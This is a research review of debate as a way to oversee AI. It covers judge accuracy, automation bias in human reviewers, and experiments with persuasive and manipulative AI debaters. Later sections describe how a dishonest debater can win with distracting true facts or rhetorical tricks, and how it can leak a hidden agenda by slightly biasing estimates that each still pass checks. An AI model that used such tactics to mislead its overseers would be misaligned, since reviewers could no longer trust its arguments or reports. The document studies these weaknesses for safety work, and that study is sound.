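Telling a judge to check more carefully helps only if it is able to check. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. Removing these demands, along with two others, raised the smaller judge's score in open consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774. That judge had been inventing faults. In one case it rejected a correct program because a line would corrupt the data when a variable equalled −1, although the line before it ruled that case out. The same change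 lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it then made more formatting errors. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' reasoning with their own, which was worse.

The June update added about 740 mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. Debate did less well against direct review. In one of those five pairings, which used the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.682 for consultancy and 0.750 for direct review. With the larger Qwen pair, debate's lead in mathematics was 15.5 points over consultancy but 4.9 over direct review. The comparison with direct review is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add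 debate to an existing review process.

### Letting the AIs reach agreement

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from difficult exams, mostly at graduate level or beyond. They kept only questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers and one was right.

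In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, both models tried to find the truth. Each turn, they looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model gave the verdict.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and exam. Eight of those wins were statistically significant, and neither loss was.

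| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

These judges did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers, so the average debate did not help them decide which side to believe. They were more accurate when they read two separate cases that did not respond to each other. The opponent's rebuttals, which are supposed to be the advantage of debate, seem to have made the judges less accurate.

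Disagreement resolution did not clearly solve the problem either. On average, it was slightly less accurate than always believing the stronger model. It was more accurate than that rule with one pair of models (67.6% against 64.9%) but much less accurate with the other (56.5% against 64.4%). However, a judge may not know which model is stronger.

The judge also had very little to do. Let T be the chance that both models end up with the right answer, D the chance that they still disagree at the end, and q the chance that the judge then picks correctly. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is approximately

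T + D × q.

In debate the models always disagree, so accuracy depends entirely on the judge. In disagreement resolution, the models disagreed on at most 4% of questions for each pair of models and exam. When they agreed, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. Judges therefore had less to decide, which explains why disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. They did 6.3 points better than with debate for one pair of models, while stronger judges did about three points worse than with debate.

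Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which is a large assumption for a method of oversight. If both models settle on the same wrong answer, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement won't catch it. In the payment example, the defender and the opponent might agree that the software is safe, and the manager would approve it without learning about time-outs. The method is a good way to get better answers from two honest AIs, but if the AIs might be dishonest, the judge needs some way to disagree with both of them.

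### Wider gaps

The experiments so far compare methods with a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead measured how results change across many levels of ability. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave the players Elo ratings, the kind used in chess to predict who will win. One of their four contests was debate, and in another a model had to hide a deliberate flaw in code.

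Elasky and colleagues report that, for the same gap in ratings, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three contests, but in all four it succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. If AI systems improve faster than their judges, a success rate measured today will overstate how often oversight will succeed later.

In debates on questions about common misconceptions, the judge's score rose with its general ability. The debaters' average score stayed the same as they improved, as it must when one side's win is the other's loss. Engels and colleagues take this as a promising sign that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters, though they assume that both debaters argue against each other. But a stronger judge also knows more of the answers before the debate starts, so some of the rise may not come from debate.

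### What the judge must still be able to check

A judge can benefit from a critic without being able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself, yet with a critic it gave the right verdict on nearly 92% of the solutions. The gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing. A specific objection to a puzzle solution is often easy to check, because the judge can compare the disputed squares with the examples. Many graduate chemistry questions have no such easy check. Two experts may disagree about which reaction happens first, and a reader who knows no chemistry can't tell from the page who is right.

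The judge must be able to tell whether the last disputed claim is true and see why it matters to the larger question. Debate can change which claim she has to judge, and a good opponent will choose one that is easy to check, if one exists. Otherwise, she has to guess. Jiang and colleagues model this by assuming that a judge with no ability of her own picks the right side half the time.

Repeating the debate helps only if the judge is right more than half the time. Suppose 101 judges rule independently and the majority decides. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority. If a debater has found a falsehood that convinces 60% of judges, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A judge must therefore at least do better than chance on the claims that debaters actually present to her.

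*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, which reports the experiment with invented countries, suggests that a judge might sometimes be able to assess the logic of an argument even when its claims are too obscure for her to weigh. Checking the logic works if one side contradicts itself, but it doesn't help if both sides reason correctly from different premises, because then she has to know which premises are true.

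The debaters can teach the judge some of the missing knowledge. If both tell the shop's manager that banks recognise duplicate payments by their reference numbers, he has some reason to believe it, because either side could gain by exposing the other's mistake. But suppose the defender then says that the new reference number is only an internal label and never reaches the bank, and the opponent says that it does. They can each explain how to read the relevant lines, but they will give him conflicting explanations, and he would need the skill they are trying to teach him to know which one to trust. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar stalemate, in which both debaters do best by making arguments too complicated for the judge to follow.

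The simulated time-out could still help him, because he can count two charges without reading any code. But he would have to trust that the test matches what the bank does.

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate. Developers should test, on problems with known answers, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. A judge could be accurate just by copying a good critic, so the audit should also include critics that try to mislead. Running the audit with the people who will do the judging would be even better, since nearly everything known about capability gaps comes from AI judges.

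## When do reviewers trust an AI too much, and does an opposing AI correct it?

People copy automated advice much as some of the AI judges seem to have copied their critics. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an AI reviewer gives the engineer a list of nine possible faults in the payment software. She makes an error of commission if she rewrites a sound line because it is on the list, and an error of omission if she approves the change because the time-out is not on the list.

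Researchers first described the bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through everything they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a newer AI tool, in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with the AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI in general.

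### Experts also follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 images, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

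Experts doing familiar work are often less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias.

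A low overall rate of harm can hide how often reviewers trust an AI too much. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong AI advice did harm in only 0.2% of the AI-assisted observations. The total used to calculate that percentage includes all the cases in which the AI was right and there was no bad advice to resist.

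Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separately examined cases in which the AI gave bad advice. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones (3% of all decisions). But the AI was wrong in only 48 of the decisions where the physician had first been right, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer.

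Citations made a large difference. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician already wavering may have rated a source more generously. Still, the result is a reason for caution about debates that rely on verified quotations, although an opponent at least has a reason to point out when a source does not support the claim.

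### What should an AI assistant show?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared ten forms of assistance for people checking whether AI-written sentences were true. The assistant was an AI that searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical person. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

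The researchers then varied what people could see of the assistant's work. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and evidence, they did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong, and accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. But once people had practised the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

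A critique usually comes with a verdict and an explanation, so it resembles the assistance that caused over-reliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer given the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people in their 2024 tests, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone. Similarly, in a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

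According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. If a critic names an input on which the payment software fails, the engineer can test it in a minute. If it argues for three pages that the design is unsound, she will probably believe it or ignore it without checking. The review also notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, so a critic that invents too many faults may lead her to ignore a real one.

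### Does overseeing an AI wear down the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. AI agents also keep asking for permission to continue, and people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers come to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, which is how the double charge would get through.

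*AI as Teammate* (2026) makes the related argument that, in medical training, each decision to hand a task to an AI may be sensible, but the skill fades as those decisions add up. It suggests going back to practising the skill.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is still limited. Much of the evidence cited in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from self-reports and early findings. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, but that does not show that engineers become worse at reviewing code. Critics could also reply that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a multi-step plan that its user has to follow as it happens. Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiments improved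 with practice, but they were still doing the checking themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Both ideas would suit debate, which might otherwise make the loss of skill worse. An engineer who reads only the dozen disputed lines doesn't practice searching 4,000 lines for a fault, which she'll need to do when the opposing AI misses one.

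They also suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's. This may reduce deference, but it doesn't prevent it. Chanda and colleagues found deference among physicians who had all written down an answer first.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Time to investigate does not always help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

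GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. They spent about 1,700 hours on the research in total, at 20 minutes a question.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One reasoned that because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", the AI must be correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, which in this case was the AI's answer. A wrong legal answer can contain many true statements about the law, and each one a participant confirmed could make the whole answer look sounder. The lists offered little protection, since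 experts thought that only 39% of the listed points for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the transcripts behind a well-known positive result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI answered hard questions better than either the people or the AI alone, and suggested that cross-examining the AI had helped. Recchia and colleagues found that, on factual exam questions, people did best when they asked the AI nothing, and those who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly.

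The reviewers may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Suppose the AI gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows 40 of the answers. If the AI is also right on 70% of the other 60, together they score 40 + 42 = 82, although the person has not checked anything the AI said. As the AI improves, it will also get those 40 right, and the person will add nothing.

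The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. But the explanation fits the results on another set of questions, about long stories that nobody had time to finish. People could not have known those answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation made no difference.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to debate, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people talk to GPT-3.5 about difficult questions and showed half of them one AI-written argument for each answer. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the opposing arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have undone some of the harm, but they did not make people more accurate than the AI. Because the model was weak and there were no rebuttals, the experiment is only limited evidence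 about a full debate.

### What changes when two AIs disagree

A judge who hears two AIs contradict each other cannot defer to both. She has to weigh their arguments, trust whichever sounds more authoritative, or fall back on what she believed before. Two experiments recorded people's answers before and after they heard the AIs, showing who changed their minds and in which direction.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Half of them held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. In debates, copies of GPT-4o argued opposing sides, while in consultancies a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell by 1.3 points, to 60.0%, over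 448 consultancies.

Carro and colleagues studied 507 people, each in only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about topics such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged debates alone, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among another 80 who heard a consultant.

The table below uses the counts from both studies to separate the answers that were right at the start from those that were wrong.

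| Study and method | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

People corrected no more of their own mistakes with debate than with consultancy. Debate did better because far fewer people gave up a right answer. An opposing AI therefore seems to protect people from a misleading adviser more than it helps them find the truth.

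How much that protection is worth depends on how often the adviser misleads. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If a is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, their accuracy would be

0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

A consultant that chose its own side and was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate's 70%, provided that people treated it the same way. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model free to choose its answer.

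The gain that Carro and colleagues report should be interpreted cautiously, because the debate judges started 10 points below the consultancy judges and below the 50% expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve. The two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.75%, are close enough that chance could easily explain the gap between groups of this size. People in two other conditions also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but it comes from more than three times as many people and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

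Debate also kept judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate judges' confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did worse.

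The judges in both studies were not told which answer the AI would have given without an assigned side. The engineer does know this, because an AI wrote the software and submitted it as finished. Recchia and colleagues warn that such knowledge could bias a judge before the debate begins. If the AI that wrote the software is usually right, the engineer may treat the opposing AI's objection as another false alarm.

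In both studies, someone also argued against every wrong answer, whereas two AIs debating the payment software might both overlook the time-out. The reviewer may then be even more likely to make an error of omission after a thorough debate about other parts of the software than after reading a list of nine problems.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues asked people about their general belief on a topic before asking about the specific claim. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Among people whose general belief was true, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 61.7% to 70.2% after a debate. Among those whose general belief was false, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Debate narrowed the gap between the two groups from 42 points to 26,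 but people who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than not. (With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither rise was statistically significant on its own.)

On COVID-19, sceptical and mainstream judges both gained about 7 points from debate. These gains are weak evidence that debate overcomes stubborn beliefs, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy, 62% and 64%. Their general views had little effect on how well they judged the specific claims, so debate had little bias to overcome. Confidence in the specific answer mattered more. Of the judges who were wrong at first, 61.5% of those with low confidence switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence. Judges who can't defer to a single AI do seem to rely partly on prior belief instead.

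Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a related one. For instance, after reading a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, a person might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. The paper concludes that the benefit transfers, since people who judged the debated claim itself scored about the same, 57.6%. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the study cannot show whether the benefit transfers. People may accept a correction on one point but keep the mistaken belief that caused the error.

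Debates corrected false beliefs less well in some AI judges than in people. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results partly reflect instruction-following, and the instruction to keep a viewpoint may have conflicted with the instruction to change it for good reasons. Small models did badly even without an assigned belief. After debates, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

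### Panels of judges

Asking several people can dilute a single judge's bias. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Weighting the votes by confidence changed the result in only two of the 72 groups after the debate, the same difference it had made before. Most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Voting also took three times as much human time as using a single judge, though confidence could help to reduce that. Among people who had judged debates, those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Their verdicts made up 28% of the judgments, so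 a developer could accept those and send the remaining cases to a panel.

Discussion did not improve accuracy in human groups that talked for three to ten minutes after a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion tended to move the minority to the majority view, whether or not that view was correct. When the researchers required these panels to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

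The accuracy of the human voting groups also depended on who was on the panel. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer 86.1% of the time in the half of the groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time in the half where most had started with a false one. An organisation that wants a panel to catch what a single reviewer would miss should therefore choose members who are likely to disagree.

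## Can persuasive but false arguments win a debate?

Even well-chosen judges hear only what the debaters tell them, and the debater who is wrong may be the better speaker. Debate works as oversight only if truth is easier to defend than falsehood before the particular judges deciding the debate. Over many debates in front of those judges, an honest debater would have to beat an equally skilled liar clearly more than half the time.

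A dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw among the many steps of a long argument, where nobody finds it. A short argument whose flaw is easy to find can also win, either because it convinces the judge or because the opponent runs out of space to answer it.

### How truth can lose before a careful judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed that truth can lose even when the judge has almost no weaknesses. In their model, the answer to a question depends on a set of facts that both debaters know. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to N each. The judge can check what they tell her, so neither gains by inventing a fact. She adjusts her belief correctly after each fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins. Her one weakness is that she doesn't consider why the debaters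 chose to show her these facts and not others.

An honest debater can win by revealing every fact the answer depends on, if the debate is long enough to reveal them all. If the answer depends on even one more fact than the debater can reveal, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

One of their examples involves distracting evidence. Suppose the payment software is sound this time, and Bob has to argue that it isn't. Each debater may reveal ten facts. Bob points out that after a time-out the software opens a second connection to the bank. This is true and sounds alarming, but it is harmless. Alice needs three facts to show why. The software has closed the first connection, it uses the second only to ask whether the payment went through, and it sends nothing more until the bank replies. Bob then raises another alarming fact that takes three to explain, and then another.

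If Bob raises d alarming facts and each needs k facts in reply, Alice has to reveal

d × k

facts. With d = 4 and k = 3, she needs twelve and has only ten. The judge still has one alarming fact that nobody has fully explained, so she decides that the software is unsafe. Neither debater has said anything false. Allowing 100 facts each doesn't help Alice if Bob can find 34 that need explaining.

Under the 2018 rule, a debater can win by refuting a single argument. This might stop Bob, since Alice would win once she explained the second connection. But the rule would also require the judge to ignore three other alarming facts.

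Some questions favour one side from the start. For example, it takes longer to prove that ten conditions all hold than to cast doubt on it. Suppose the judge thinks each condition is equally likely to hold or fail, and the honest debater only has time to show her that five hold. She will still put the chance that all ten hold at 1 in 32, even if the dishonest debater never addresses the conditions.

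With other questions, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by swapping the order of the speakers. If the swap makes a large difference to how well they do, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

Debate does better in the model when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Their order then doesn't matter, and each debater should present its strongest evidence. But a short debate can still mislead the judge. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the wrong answer has five arguments that each multiply its odds by four, and the right answer has thirty that each multiply its odds by two. After five arguments each, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, so a judge who stopped there would be confident and wrong. After eleven turns each, the odds are 2 to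 1 in favour of the right answer, because the debater defending the wrong answer has run out of arguments.

### Four ways to sway a verdict

The judge in this model calculates perfectly, but people also respond to how a debater presents the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured this with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without having read the story, and had to decide which suspect was guilty.

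In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. Marks of pointed heels in the carpet show that Fiona Duncan took it. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

Each side gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. In four of the debates, neither side used any manipulation. In the other 64, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

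- Anchoring: the debater kept returning to the facts in its opening speech, so that they framed everything later.
- Fallacies: the debater relied on a flaw in reasoning, such as presenting two explanations as the only ones possible.
- Jargon: the debater used legal or forensic language that added nothing to the argument.
- Length: the debater used more words and added a supporting reason.

Half of the rewrites favored the side that was right and half the side that was wrong. If the rewrites had no effect, the favored side would have won about half the verdicts. The favored side won 174 of 297, or 58.6%. Liu and colleagues estimate that the rewrites shifted verdicts toward the favored side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

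The estimates for the separate manipulations were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own. Each came from only about 75 people, too few to show which tactics work or whether some work better than others.

Two of the tactics may not count as manipulation. One is tying later arguments to facts established at the start, which most debate teachers would recommend. The other is giving an extra supporting reason, which may justify changing one's mind. Jargon and fallacies more clearly replace substance with style. Their estimated effects were the smallest, though chance could easily explain the difference.

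The debates without manipulation make the result harder to interpret.

| Side that used the manipulation | People | Share who believed the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Manipulation by the second speaker seems to have been very effective, but the first speaker did no better with manipulation than without it. Perhaps the tactics work best for whoever speaks last. Or the four original debates may have been unusually favourable to the first speaker, which is plausible with so few. The 95% interval doesn't settle this, because it accounts for chance in the selection of people but not of stories.

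### Judges who were right half the time

Judges chose the real culprit about 51% of the time, no better than a coin toss, whether or not the debaters used manipulation. Manipulation helped the true side as often as the false one, so it is unsurprising that it made no difference overall. It is more worrying that, on these stories, truth was no easier to defend than falsehood even when both debaters argued without tricks.

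The stories were hard, and the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. The results were much worse than in the earlier debates about hidden stories, where a well-chosen quotation could often settle the question. In a detective story, both sides can agree on a fact, such as the colonel having large pockets, and still disagree about what it means.

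Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that people favour the first speaker. However, the true side always spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest and second in the other two, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from the effect of the story's difficulty. Running the same debates in both orders, as in Kovařík and Carey's test, would have separated them.

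People were poor at noticing manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had seen a manipulated debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had seen an unmanipulated one. Only 30% of the people in manipulated debates correctly identified the side responsible. Those who did had chosen that side in their verdicts less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. They may have decided that a speaker was biased because they had already rejected the argument.

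Judges who said they knew the type of manipulation well were just as likely to follow it as other judges. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they were not. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

### An opponent that could not object

The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument, not the manipulated one. If a debater presented a false choice between two explanations, the opponent couldn't point out a third. The opponent also couldn't explain the language in plain terms to the judge when a debater used forensic jargon to hide a weak point.

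Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes manipulation like this. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence people "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opposing side in their experiment had no chance to respond to the manipulation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a live opponent would have reduced the 8.6-point shift, or by how much.

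The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. If a debate failed, they generated it again. This selection makes the 8.6-point shift larger than one would expect from a debater that used jargon or long sentences at random. But a debater that learns in training which tactics win may face far stronger selection, so the shift could also understate the risk.

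For comparing debate with human review, the study's most important omission is a group of judges who saw the manipulated argument without an opponent. Everyone judged a two-sided debate, so the results don't show whether debate reduced or increased the argument's effect. If the same speech would have moved a reader by 20 points without an opponent, then the opponent removed more than half of its effect, even without being able to answer it properly. If it would have moved that reader by only 5 points, the debate made things worse.

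The study also had no direct review condition, in which people would have read the detective story themselves. That would have removed both debaters' influence, but people would have had to read the whole story. Direct review still leaves some room for manipulation. An AI that writes a report can fill it with jargon, and one that writes software can add reassuring comments beside a line that charges a customer twice. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The study shows that presentation can change some verdicts in a debate, but not that debate is more vulnerable to manipulation than the alternatives.

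### When both sides are equally persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems persuaded people better than expert humans did. This is a problem for any arrangement in which a person hears only one AI argue. In a debate, the person hears two AIs argue opposing sides, and if they are equally skilled, their persuasiveness may largely cancel out.

The estimates from Liu and colleagues can illustrate how that might work. Their statistical model adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks a side. Let t be the advantage that the truth gives the honest debater, a the effect of the honest debater's manipulation, and b the effect of the liar's. Extending the model to let both sides manipulate, the honest debater's odds of winning would be

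log(odds) = t + a − b.

Suppose the honest side would win 60% of plain debates, so t is about 0.41. One-sided manipulation in the study had an average effect of about 0.37. If only the liar manipulates, the honest side's chance of winning falls to about 51%. If both sides manipulate equally well, it returns to 60%.

Khan and colleagues' results also support this, since their judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. But when the debaters' manipulation cancels out, only whatever advantage the truth already had, t, remains. In the plain detective debates, judges were right about 51% of the time, so t was close to zero and two perfectly matched debaters would have left the judges guessing.

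The two effects may also be unequal even if the debaters are copies of the same model, because a liar with no good argument has more use for a fallacy than an honest debater with a sound argument. The main analysis by Liu and colleagues combines cases where the right side used manipulation with cases where the wrong side did, and nobody in the study judged a debate in which both sides used it. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the effects cancel out, but the study did not show that they do.

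A debate between equally persuasive debaters can also be very unstable. If each speech completely persuades the judge until she hears the next one, the last speaker always wins. Developers who want to rely on balance between debaters should at least check that the verdict stays the same when the speaking order changes.

### A right verdict and a chosen impression

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes another danger of persuasive debaters, besides the risk that they win with a false answer. A debater could use the exchange to influence what else the judge learns, even if she reaches the right verdict and each statement is accurate as far as she can check.

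Suppose the engineer correctly rules that the payment software is faulty. The winning AI could have demonstrated the fault in a dozen true ways, but it chose examples that all involved code from one outside supplier. She now thinks the supplier is incompetent, although its code is no worse than anyone else's, and she will probably argue against renewing its contract.

An opponent may not try to prevent this. Its reward depends on the verdict about the software, so it gains by defending the supplier only if that helps it win. A single AI reporting to a reviewer could choose its examples just as freely. A reviewer who reads the code herself is less exposed to selective examples, because nobody else chooses which parts she sees.

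The paper formalises this by giving a debater two goals. One is the task, such as winning the debate, with score Φ. The other is a hidden goal, with score Ψ. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is how much it cares about the hidden goal, but it considers only strategies that keep its performance on the task above a set level. If many arguments would win, it can pick the one that best serves the hidden goal.

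The paper applies this to a form of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates the probability of each next step in a computation, and Bob can challenge an estimate he thinks is wrong. The judge has to allow some error because she can only check an estimate by sampling. For a computation whose result is not very sensitive to small errors (K = 1 in the paper's notation), the judge accepts an estimate if it is within 1/600 of the sampled value, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can therefore make her estimates slightly too high when a hidden fact is true and slightly too low when it is false. Each estimate looks accurate, and Alice is still likely to win.

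One such estimate reveals almost nothing. But the information in the transcript can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until there is nothing left to reveal, so a thousand rounds could reveal about a thousand times as much as one. The information also grows with the square of the bias, so if Alice shades her estimates twice as far, they reveal about four times as much.

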